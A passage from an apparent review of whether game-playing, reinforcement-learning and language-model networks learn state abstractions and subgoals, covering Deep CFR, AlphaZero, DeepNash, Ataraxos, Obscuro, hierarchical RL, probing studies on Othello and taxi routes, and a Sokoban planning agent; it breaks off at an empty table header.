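The memory holds up to 40 million information sets per player. Once it is full, the program keeps a random selection from the whole run. A version that kept only the newest samples became more exploitable after its memory filled.

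The first test was flop hold'em, a shortened form of limit hold'em. The game has over a billion information sets, and the network had 98,948 weights, or roughly one for every 10,000 sets. The network became about as hard to exploit as a CFR strategy that used 3.6 million buckets, which a clustering algorithm had built from poker-specific features. Its exploitability was 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 47 for neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), the leading earlier method that used networks instead of buckets.

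In full limit hold'em, both network methods played against CFR strategies that used abstractions of three different sizes. The table gives the network methods' winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, each with an error of ±2.

| Opponent's buckets | Deep CFR | NFSP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 million | +6 | −40 |
| 33 million | −6 | −49 |
| 330 million | −11 | −55 |

Deep CFR lost narrowly to the two finer abstractions. For comparison, human professionals lost by about 52 in 2007 to Polaris, a program with roughly 300 million buckets. Deep CFR played almost as well as the best bucketed abstraction without the expert features used to build its buckets, which is good evidence for the third view.

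The method's regret is also provably bounded, and the bound shrinks as the network's predictions improve. But the bound grows with the number of information sets, so in a game with a billion of them it is useful only if the prediction error is tiny.

*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* says that Deep CFR lets an agent "intrinsically abstract and generalize" from samples. It argues that tabular CFR can improve its play at an information set only by visiting it, while a network may play sensibly at one it has never seen. Unlike bucketing, a network can also share information between hands to different degrees. A sample from a pair of nines might shift the prediction for a pair of tens a lot and the prediction for a seven and a two very little, and these amounts can change during training.

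The paper's own method drops the second network. It stores the regret network from every iteration, each under 400 kilobytes. At the start of a game, it randomly picks one of these networks, favoring later ones, and uses it for the whole game. The resulting strategies were less exploitable than Deep CFR's in a small poker game. The experiments measure how well the strategies play, so they are better evidence that the networks generalize than that they form abstractions.

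### From AlphaZero to hidden pieces

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, remains the best-known case of a program that learned a large game without a designed abstraction. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, the expected result. It starts with random weights and plays against itself. Before each move, the program looks ahead along many lines of play. It favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network considers likely and that have led to good positions. The share of tries that each move receives is π. When the game ends with a result z of 1, 0 or −1, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

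(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term moves the predicted result towards the real one, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. If the network gives a move a probability of 50% and the search uses 70% of its tries on it, training raises the network's probability towards 70%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

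AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. In a match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network had to be good at picking promising moves in positions it had never seen.

AlphaZero's search requires the true position. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ ways, and an opponent learns a piece's rank only in battle. The search methods that worked in poker require too much computation with this much hidden information. Self-play can also cycle among strategies, as CFR does before its strategies are averaged.

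DeepMind's DeepNash, described by Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, does without search. To stop the circling, it changes each player's reward for an action a to

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

plus the matching term for the opponent with the sign reversed. This penalizes a player for moving away from a reference strategy π_ref, and with the penalty learning settles at a fixed point. DeepNash makes that point the new reference and starts again. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. With a reference of 99.9% heads for both, the players first settle at 89.6% and 26.3% heads, and repeating the process takes them to the equilibrium of 50% each.

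DeepNash won 42 of 50 Stratego games on the website Gravon and ranked third there. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built the next strong Stratego program, doubt that this shows DeepNash played as well as the top humans (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). Most strong players had left the site by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know that they were playing a program whose strategy never changed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

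Their own program, Ataraxos, clearly surpassed the best humans, beating four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Ataraxos also learns by self-play with a penalty, which starts strong and weakens over time as the learning steps shrink. A separate network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program draws many possible arrangements from that network, plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves, and adjusts its move probabilities once based on the results. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

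The search helped, but the trained network was already strong without it. Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, a difference that predicts a score of about 67% against the network alone. In Barrage, a version of the game with eight pieces per side, the network without search won a 50-game series against each of three top-ranked players, though it beat the player ranked first by only 26 to 21, with 3 draws.

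The approach has also worked in a strategy game with continuous action. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for a week on four graphics processors, rewarding it only according to whether it won or lost. The network beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

### Superhuman play without training on the game

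Fog-of-war chess hides any square that a player's pieces can't move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, which plays this game and beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. Obscuro doesn't use buckets, but it isn't trained end to end either.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, usually up to a million. It samples at most a few hundred of them, builds a small game around them and solves it with a fast form of CFR. It then extends the most relevant lines and solves the game again, repeating this until time runs out. To keep the game small, it drops positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows about the other's knowledge. It evaluates the ends of the lines with Stockfish 14, whose network was trained on ordinary chess, where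 all the pieces are visible.

Zhang and Sandholm also replaced Stockfish with a simple formula that counts material and visible squares. The full program scored 81.9% against this version, which still scored 55% against the best earlier program. Both the evaluation and the search matter, and the search is strong enough to make up for a crude evaluation. Superhuman results in the hardest games can come from quite different sources, so a result alone is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

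### What people still chose

Each of these programs also relies on decisions by its designers:

| Program | Input | Outputs and layout | Search and other aids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep CFR | Cards by rank and suit, ignoring order within a round; a slot for each possible bet | Separate branches for cards and bets; one output per action | CFR; no search during play |
| AlphaZero | Board grids based on the rules | One network for moves and value | Exact rules; search in training and play |
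| DeepNash | 82 grids, including the last 40 moves | Separate outputs for placing a piece, choosing one and moving it | No search; filters for unlikely moves and obvious mistakes |
| Ataraxos | 455 grids for the board and its history, and 32 for recent moves | Separate networks for setup, moves and hidden pieces | Search during play; a shorter limit on moves without a battle in training |
| Obscuro | Every position that fits the observations | Stockfish's evaluation | CFR and search; chooses among at most three moves |

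*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes DeepNash's separate outputs, which split a Stratego move into two choices. This split is set before training begins. Deep CFR was tested on limit poker, where the rules fix the bet sizes, so nobody had to choose them. Its network has one output per action, so in no-limit poker someone would have to decide which bets to include.

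The input encoding matters most here, because it can determine in advance which situations look alike to the network. Many of Ataraxos's input grids record events that Stratego players would consider revealing, such as whether a piece has ever threatened an enemy of a certain rank or passed up a chance to attack one. Others record which pieces have protected each other. Sokota and colleagues explain that the program uses history through these features and doesn't learn across time directly. If two games differ only in moves older than the last 32 and have identical features, the network can't tell them apart, so the encoding is a handmade state abstraction, though a very fine-grained one.

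Networks that process the sequence of moves directly were much better at guessing hidden pieces for the same amount of computation, but they brought no similar gain in self-play, where they used too much time and memory. Ataraxos needed much less training than DeepNash, but it also started with a far more detailed description of the game, so better training can't explain all of the improvement.

### Good moves do not reveal the grouping

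Suppose a player holds the ace and king of spades before any shared cards are dealt. GameShrink would merge this hand with the ace and king of hearts. Deep CFR's network receives different numbers for spades and hearts, and only training makes its outputs for the two hands similar. It might learn one rule that ignores the suit, or four rules that roughly agree, and its exploitability could be the same in both cases. Because the network has fewer than 100,000 weights, it must reuse some of what it learns across hands, but this limit doesn't determine what it reuses.

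The Stratego program Ataraxos has a similar symmetry built in, rather than left for the network to learn in training. A setup is worth the same as its mirror image, and the program enforces this by randomly choosing whether to flip each setup the network produces.

Another experiment by Sokota and colleagues suggests that the network's estimates describe games against itself better than they describe Stratego in general. The search normally includes a penalty for straying too far from the network's choice of move. Without that penalty, the program's rating fell to 1733, well below the 2095 the network achieved with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the network that don't carry over to other opponents.

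Exploitability would be a stricter test than match results, but it is impractical to measure in a game as large as Stratego. Even a perfect score would not show how the network chooses its moves. Researchers have to examine the network's activations, as they have done with AlphaZero, to find out whether it represents similar situations alike.

### Flat agents that matched hierarchical ones

The third view also applies to actions, where it holds that a flat agent can do without built-in subgoals. For years the best evidence for this came from *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019). In its four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or move a block. Hierarchical agents such as HIRO, in which one network sets subgoals for another, did well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

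HIRO's subgoals normally lasted ten steps, both when the robot gathered experience and when the upper network learned from it. Nachum and colleagues varied the two lengths separately. Any length above one step worked about equally well for learning. Longer subgoals during exploration helped on three of the tasks, but even with one-step subgoals HIRO often did better than the flat agents.

They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, taking 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. It nearly matched HIRO in the maze and was competitive on the other three tasks, as long as it used multi-step rewards, adding up the real rewards over three steps before relying on its own estimate of what would follow. A flat agent could evidently learn the behaviour once it had the right experience to learn from.

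Finally, Nachum and colleagues gave flat agents better ways to explore. Explore & Exploit switches every few steps between a policy that seeks reward and one that heads for random locations. Switching Ensemble has five policies that all seek reward, and picks one at random for several steps at a time. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration.

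Explore & Exploit still has some designed structure, because one of its policies practises reaching goals in coordinates that people chose. Switching Ensemble has no goals, so it is the better evidence. The study didn't test whether a hierarchy helps on later tasks, where defenders of hierarchy expect much of the benefit.

Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, question the conclusion because hierarchical agents often keep a large lead even when all agents learn from a fixed set of recordings and don't explore at all. They attribute part of this lead to the data. A recorded movement is much more likely to be a good way to reach a place a few steps ahead than a distant goal, so a policy for nearby subgoals is easier to learn.

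Their method, SAW, first trains such a policy. It then trains a flat policy to reach distant goals by copying what the first policy would do for subgoals taken from the recordings. Subgoals that bring the goal closer get more weight. The finished agent chooses primitive actions directly. The table gives success rates in percent on some of the hardest tasks.

| Task | Best flat method without explicit subgoals | HIQL (hierarchical) | SAW (flat, trained with subgoals) |
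| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 16 | 65 | 73 |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 3 | 12 | 35 |
| Robot arm with drawers, buttons and a window | 51 | 38 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, seen in images | 47 | 6 | 10 |

An agent apparently doesn't need a hierarchy when it acts, but subgoals in training often help a great deal. SAW is flat once trained, but its designers built subgoals into its training objective. In the last row, however, a flat method without subgoals was far ahead. Zhou and Kao found that training the value estimates failed there for both HIQL and SAW, so good subgoals depend on good value estimates.

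### When a simulator cannot supply the experience

Ataraxos trained on 208 billion steps of play, which a robot making ten decisions a second would need about 660 years to collect. The Stratego simulator handles around 10 million board updates per second, and the Generals.io simulator reaches 40 million frames per second on a single graphics processor. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their claim to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators.

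Self-play also makes a rare reward easier to find. A Stratego player gets no reward until the game ends, but when two equally weak players meet, one of them usually wins, so the network can learn from the result. A robot that moves at random in a large maze may never reach the exit. So even if training works with a reward that comes only at the end of a game, it may not work when the agent hardly ever succeeds.

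Long tasks cause a separate problem. AlphaZero learns its values from the final results of games, but many methods train each value estimate on a later one. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) argue that the errors then add up. They tested this with a simulated combination lock, in which one of two actions is correct at each position and a mistake sends the agent back to the start. With 4,096 positions and one-step estimates, information about the goal has to pass through thousands of estimates to reach the start. With 64-step estimates, it has to pass through only 64. Agents with one-step estimates fitted their training targets about as well as those with 64-step estimates, but their Q-values were much further from the true values.

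Park and colleagues then trained standard flat methods on four long robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps each. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents exact states instead of images and made sure the recordings covered the necessary behaviour. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Their performance often levelled off well before the data ran out. Enlarging the networks to as many as 591 million weights helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

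Looking several steps ahead when estimating values considerably improved a flat agent on many of the tasks. On others, including the one with the cubes, only agents with a hierarchical policy succeeded at all. SHARSA, which combines both techniques, was the only method to make real progress on all four. Its upper policy generates several subgoals similar to situations in the recordings and picks the one with the highest estimated value. A lower policy then imitates the recorded actions that lead there.

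This counts against the strongest reading of Sutton's bitter lesson, since a thousand times more data than usual didn't make up for the missing structure. SHARSA didn't master all the tasks either, and Park and colleagues can't rule out that a much larger flat network would do better. But with the computation available to them, flat agents didn't learn to break up the longest tasks.

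## Do trained networks group together the states that matter?

A network with a good state abstraction distinguishes states that call for different behaviour and treats the others alike. Strong play alone doesn't show how a network groups states, so researchers examine its activations and how it treats states that should count as the same. Evidence that a network distinguishes states is easier to collect than evidence that it treats them alike, because finding information in a network is simpler than showing that the network ignores it.

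### What a probe shows

A probe that works on new situations shows that the activations contain a fact in a form a small classifier can read. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe three ways this result can mean little. The input may already contain the fact in an equally readable form, so the network didn't have to learn it. The output may contain the fact, so the task practically forced the network to represent it. Or the later layers may never use the part of the activations that the probe reads.

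All three problems come up in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), which probes two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learned to simulate Atari games by predicting the next frame. The probes score 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and below 0 for anything worse. In Breakout, a linear probe read the paddle's position from IRIS with a score of 0.999, but a probe on the raw pixels did just as well. The ball's horizontal position is a more informative test, because the score was −1.31 from the pixels and 0.85 from IRIS. Even so, IRIS was trained to predict the next frame, which it could hardly do without encoding where the ball is.

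To test whether IRIS uses these positions, Zhang shifted its activations in the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more. But a large shift in any direction might have that effect, and Zhang did not compare these results with shifts in random directions.

Interventions are better evidence when they change behaviour in the specific way that the fact predicts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive. The network produced negative text when researchers fixed this neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1.

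### Keeping what the task needs

Li, Cao and Cheung looked for both the facts a language model should keep and the ones it could drop. In their planning task, REPLACE, the prompt gives the current and target contents of each container in a row. The model can move one step left or right, grab an object or put one down. In one example, the model must end up holding a letter from Basket A and move a beer from Basket B to Crate A. Once it reaches Basket A, the best next action is to grab the letter.

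The task is simple enough that we can calculate which facts each formal abstraction criterion requires. Preserving rewards and transitions requires the current and target locations of all the objects. Preserving Q-values requires much less, mainly the model's position, the objects within reach and the containers still to visit. To preserve only the best action, the next object and its direction are enough. No criterion requires the containers' names.

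They trained a separate probe for each fact, using the activations from which the model predicts its next action. Some facts are easier to guess than others, so they converted each probe's score x into a recovery rate:

recovery rate = max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β) × 100%,

where β is the score from guessing at random in proportion to how common each answer is. If guessing scores 0.5 and the probe scores 0.8, the recovery rate is 60%.

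With only two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 13B solved 3% of the tasks in GRIPPER, the version with a row of containers. After fine-tuning on 10,000 solved tasks, it solved 88%. Mistral 7B went from 2% to 92% and Llama 3 8B from 10% to 89%. In COOK, where the containers are rooms on a small grid, all three rose from about 2% to at least 85%. The table shows recovery rates for Llama 2 13B on GRIPPER, in percent.

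| Fact | Coarsest criterion that requires it | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container names | None | 21 | 18 |
| Where each object is now | Rewards and transitions | 4 | 8 |
| Where each object should end up | Rewards and transitions | 11 | 11 |
| The model's own position | Q-values | 17 | 98 |
| Objects within reach | Q-values | 44 | 91 |
| Objects it is holding | Q-values | 32 | 29 |
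| Containers still to visit | Q-values | 0 | 59 |
| Next object | Best action | 12 | 80 |
| Direction of the next object | Best action | 18 | 92 |

Fine-tuning made most facts that matter for choosing an action much easier to recover, while recovery stayed low for facts that don't matter for that choice. An exception was the objects the model is holding, which matter but became no easier to recover. The largest Phi-3 model, which solved 19% of the tasks without fine-tuning, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Models close to chance generally didn't retain any level of abstraction well. However, Mistral already had a recovery rate of 59% for its own position when it solved only 2% of the tasks, so a model may not be able to act on a fact even when that fact can be recovered.

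The models still contained the other facts. When Li, Cao and Cheung probed the activations at the words that name the objects, they recovered the objects' locations almost perfectly. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can retrieve information from those words when needed, so it doesn't have to carry the whole state to the point where it picks an action. The grouping in the table applies only at that point.

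Another experiment changed the task so that objects also had to have the right colour. A model fine-tuned on the original task kept no recoverable information about whether a nearby object still had the wrong colour. In a model fine-tuned on the new task, the recovery rate for this information was 38%, while the rate for each object's plain colour stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the task determines what the model keeps. Adding random detours to the training solutions did not make the models keep a more general representation.

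The study has no interventions, so it can't show that the models act on these facts. It is also unsurprising that the next object and its direction can be recovered, since they are nearly identical to the next words of the answer. The containers to visit later are better evidence, but their recovery rate is only 59%.

### Chess positions and camera images

Since AlphaZero saw no human games, any human concept in its network must have come from self-play or from the description of the board. McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), probed the network for a wide range of these concepts and traced when and in which layers they appeared. Many became detectable during training. Detecting the balance of material is weak evidence that the network learned the concept, because a linear probe can calculate it by adding up the pieces in the input. Concepts such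 as threats to the king are harder to extract from the input.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations, rather than a list of human concepts, for directions that distinguish some lines of play from others. They then chose positions that illustrate each direction. Four top grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in these positions and became better at solving new positions based on the same concepts. The directions group positions in a way that people can learn from, but this doesn't show how AlphaZero groups positions that none of these concepts cover.

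*Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (Qi, Yin and Yang, 2025) reports something closer to state abstraction in networks that learn to imitate an expert's actions from images. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the networks produced similar codes for images that called for the same action. In a task about pushing an object to a target, the codes clustered by where the object was relative to the target. The networks weren't explicitly trained to form clusters, but training them to output the expert's action directly encourages them to separate images by action, so the result mostly supports grouping by the next move. Explicitly training the image encoder to form such clusters also improved performance by 10% to 35% when there were few demonstrations.

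### The board or the list of legal moves

Othello became the standard test of whether a network trained only on sequences infers the situation that produced them. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves without showing it the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that probes of this model identified the contents of the squares with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. When Li's team edited the model's activations to represent a different board, its predicted moves changed to fit that board. Nanda and colleagues later found that even linear probes work if they distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white.

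Li, Cao and Cheung propose a simpler explanation. The network's task was to predict legal moves, and they argue that the full list of legal moves is enough to recover most of the board. If so, a network that groups positions only by their legal moves would pass the probing test. The interventions don't rule this out, because researchers judged them by which next moves the network predicted to be legal.

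*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the two possibilities by checking how a trained network extrapolates from a small amount of new information. If the network represents the board, what it learns about one position should carry over to others with the same board. Othello models instead extrapolated according to the set of legal next moves. This supports the simpler explanation's conclusion but counts against its premise that the legal moves nearly determine the board, because if they did, the experiment could not have distinguished the two groupings.

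Yuan and Søgaard reach a more favourable conclusion. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that a simple transformation could closely align the activations of one with those of another. After training on the largest set of artificial games, for instance, GPT-2 and BART had an average similarity of 93%. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than earlier probes provided. But two networks could also align closely if both grouped positions by legal moves. The models were less reliable at producing two moves in a row. Those trained on all the championship games made errors at least 22% of the time on this task, while some made errors less than 4% of the time on single moves.

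Grouping by legal next moves is a kind of state abstraction that suits the training objective. It also does little harm to a transformer's predictions, because the transformer rereads the entire history at every step and can separate two positions later, once they allow different moves. The drawback is similar to that of grouping states by their best action. Two positions with the same options now may lead to very different games, and a network that has merged them has a poor basis for learning anything else about them. In the same study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that a network that predicted planetary orbits very accurately failed in this way when it had to predict the forces on the planets. Its answers followed a nonsensical law, with no sign of Newton's mechanics.

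### Two routes to the same corner

A more direct way to test grouping is to bring a network to the same state by two routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gives a start and a destination, then moves such as "north" and "east". The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

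A high rate of legal moves doesn't show that a program keeps track of the board. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play goes on until the board is full, a program that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

The compression test compares two routes to the same state. The program samples up to 30 continuations to which the model gives a probability above 1% at every step after one route. It then checks whether each continuation also meets that threshold after the other route, and the model fails if any does not. The distinction test checks whether the model finds the right differences between two states that allow different continuations. In a third test, the program sometimes replaces the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. All figures in the table are percentages.

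| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Passes compression test | Valid trips, 1% detours | Valid trips, 10% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 69 | 8 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 52 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

In the first row, a probe can usually recover the taxi's location, but the model treats two routes to the same place alike only one time in ten. So the model doesn't base its next prediction on location alone. The model trained on random walks did much better and was nearly perfect on the distinction test, but it still failed half of the compression tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by its directions, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed above other streets.

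They found a similar contrast in Othello. A model trained on random artificial games passed the compression test 98% of the time, while one trained on championship games almost never passed. Part of this failure may not be a fault, because earlier moves reveal something about the players, and a good predictor of human games should take that into account. For example, a legal blunder could have a probability above 1% after a weak player's opening and below 1% after a strong player's. But this doesn't explain the detour results. With 10% of its moves replaced, the championship model completed a legal game only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games.

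Good grouping therefore seems to depend heavily on the training data. Expert play and shortest paths cover only a small part of the possible states and rarely reach the same state in very different ways. Random play does so much more often, which encourages the network to treat different histories alike. This differs from the result in REPLACE, where random detours didn't help, but those models had much less training and could read the starting position in the prompt.

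In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training is part of the problem because it tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity through several disconnected pieces, for example if a poker network learned a separate rule for each suit. It is entangled if things that should be independent influence each other, for example if adjusting the rule for spades also changed how the network bets with an unrelated hand.

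Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Networks evolved through an open-ended search had orderly internal parts, while networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same pictures did not. It is unclear how far this applies to large networks that learn from varied data. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two networks can agree on all observed data and still respond differently when someone intervenes on their internal parts.

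### Structure that forms but goes unused

Language models can also build representations of new structures from their prompts. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a hidden grid and gave a model the sequence of words visited on a random walk. As the walk got longer, the model's activations for the words became arranged like the grid.

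One measure of this is the normalized Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where h_i is the average activation for word i, A_ij is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all pairs. Take three words in a row whose activations are single numbers. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 2/6, or about 0.33. If the second and third words swap values, it rises to 5/6, because neighbours are now further apart than they need to be.

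In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a grid. Four open models could usually name a valid next word if they continued the walk immediately. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came after a few formatting symbols, although they represented the grid equally well in both cases.

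In a harder test, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and had to apply it to another word. On a grid of 16 words, their best accuracy was around 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule itself. The grid structure was also weaker in the activations for the examples than for the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely inert.

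They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, 2025 models that can write out their reasoning before answering. These did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Two versions of Gemini solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so the difficulty again lay in working out the grid and using it.

This failure is at least partly due to prompting. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) added up to 32 solved examples to the prompt, each with its own walk and a different assignment of words. Accuracy improved in all nine models tested. A probe could decode the grid about equally well with or without the examples, so the examples had not improved the models' representation of the grid.

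Matsutani and colleagues tested whether solved examples in the prompt made the models rely more on the grid. They erased the part of the activations that encoded it, repeatedly because later layers can restore missing information, and compared the effect with erasing an unrelated part of the same size. The extra damage from removing the grid was larger when the prompt contained solved examples. The examples had also moved the grid into a different part of the activations, perhaps one that later layers read more easily. Part of the gain probably came from shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the possible answers, but the comparison with random erasures is much better evidence that the models use the grid than a probe alone.

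### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves what a capable agent must have learned. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another. Each goal given to the agent is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The paper also assumes that, for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

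The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can push a stuck door, and only the robot has had a chance to learn the probability P that a push opens it. The robot must choose between making the door open at most 20 times in 100 pushes and making it open more than 20 times. A capable robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, and its first action can reveal its choice. Raising the number from 20 until the choice changes gives an estimate of P. If P is 0.3 and n = 101, the estimate from a perfect agent is off by at most about 0.065. For an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.092.

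The proof does not cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect agent of that kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They also tested the method in an environment with 20 states, where it recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

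The theorem weakens the case for trying to build general agents without a world model, but it doesn't show that they form abstractions. It proves that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but the agent may not plan with that model or store it in its activations in any convenient form. The theorem also concerns the original, detailed states. If goals can involve the colour of the walls, the agent must be able to predict the colour, so an agent that can pursue every possible goal can discard very little. Rare transitions are the main exception, because the bound allows large relative errors for them. An agent with a narrower set of goals might group states much more coarsely, but the theorem doesn't determine which groups it would form. It is also unclear how the result extends to games with hidden information.

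### A test that would decide the question

A decisive experiment needs a task whose correct grouping researchers can calculate in advance. The street map would work, with one irrelevant detail added to the input, such as the taxi's colour. Researchers would train networks of several sizes only to complete trips, then test them in three steps:

1. They compare routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The network should allow the same continuations after each of them, whatever the taxi's colour, and should still complete the trip after a detour.
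2. Using half of the routes, they find the part of the activations that encodes the taxi's state. They then copy this part from one trip into another, using only routes from the other half, and replace it everywhere that later steps can read it. The network should continue as if the taxi were at the new place for the rest of the trip, and copying a random part of the same size should not have this effect.
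3. They change the task so that colour matters, for example by closing some streets to yellow taxis. They compare how much training the network needs with what an untrained network needs, and with what a network needs if its designers gave it the correct grouping from the start.

A network that passed the first two steps would be grouping the states and acting on that grouping. If copying changed only the next turn, the network would be grouping states by their immediate options. If copying worked for some routes but failed for others that lead to the same place, the representation would be fractured. The third step would show whether the grouping helps when the task changes, since a network can pass the first two and still have to learn the new task almost from scratch.

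## Do networks trained one step at a time form subgoals?

A flat agent outputs one action at a time, but its activations may already determine where the next twenty actions will lead. If so, the network has formed a subgoal that nobody built in. Behaviour alone can't prove this, so researchers look for an internal signal they can change to redirect a whole sequence of actions. The best evidence comes from a puzzle-solving agent, language models that write verse, and networks that learned to imitate other agents.

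### A puzzle agent without a planner

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this puzzle with ordinary reinforcement learning. The network has no model of the game and no search procedure. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the network updates each set mainly from the sets for neighbouring squares. The standard version has three of these memory layers and runs through them three times before every move.

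After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels. Three networks with the structure of a planning algorithm built into them solved 84%, 57% and 56%. The agent's success on harder levels also rose by about 5% when Guez and colleagues made it wait a few steps at the start. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting. The researchers took the benefit of extra time as a sign of planning, which they defined by behaviour alone.

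Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the internal activity of an agent of this type. For each square, the probes had to read the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the episode had ended. Each probe received just the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, yet it did far better than a probe that received the board. Adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped. The agent apparently stores its intended route as a map with one arrow per square. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces these arrows to individual channels in the memory, whose activity directly represents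 the tendency of the agent or a box to move in a particular direction.

The arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In examples that Bush and colleagues chose, the paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaces a short, blocked route with a longer one. In a more systematic test, the agent had to wait for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, and the arrows became better predictions of its later moves as it waited.

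To check that the agent follows the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the routes are for the agent itself, and in others they are for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its direction for an arrow to the activations of the first square on the long route. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent then solved the level by the long route, with random directions of similar size for comparison.

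| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe directions | Box's path, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
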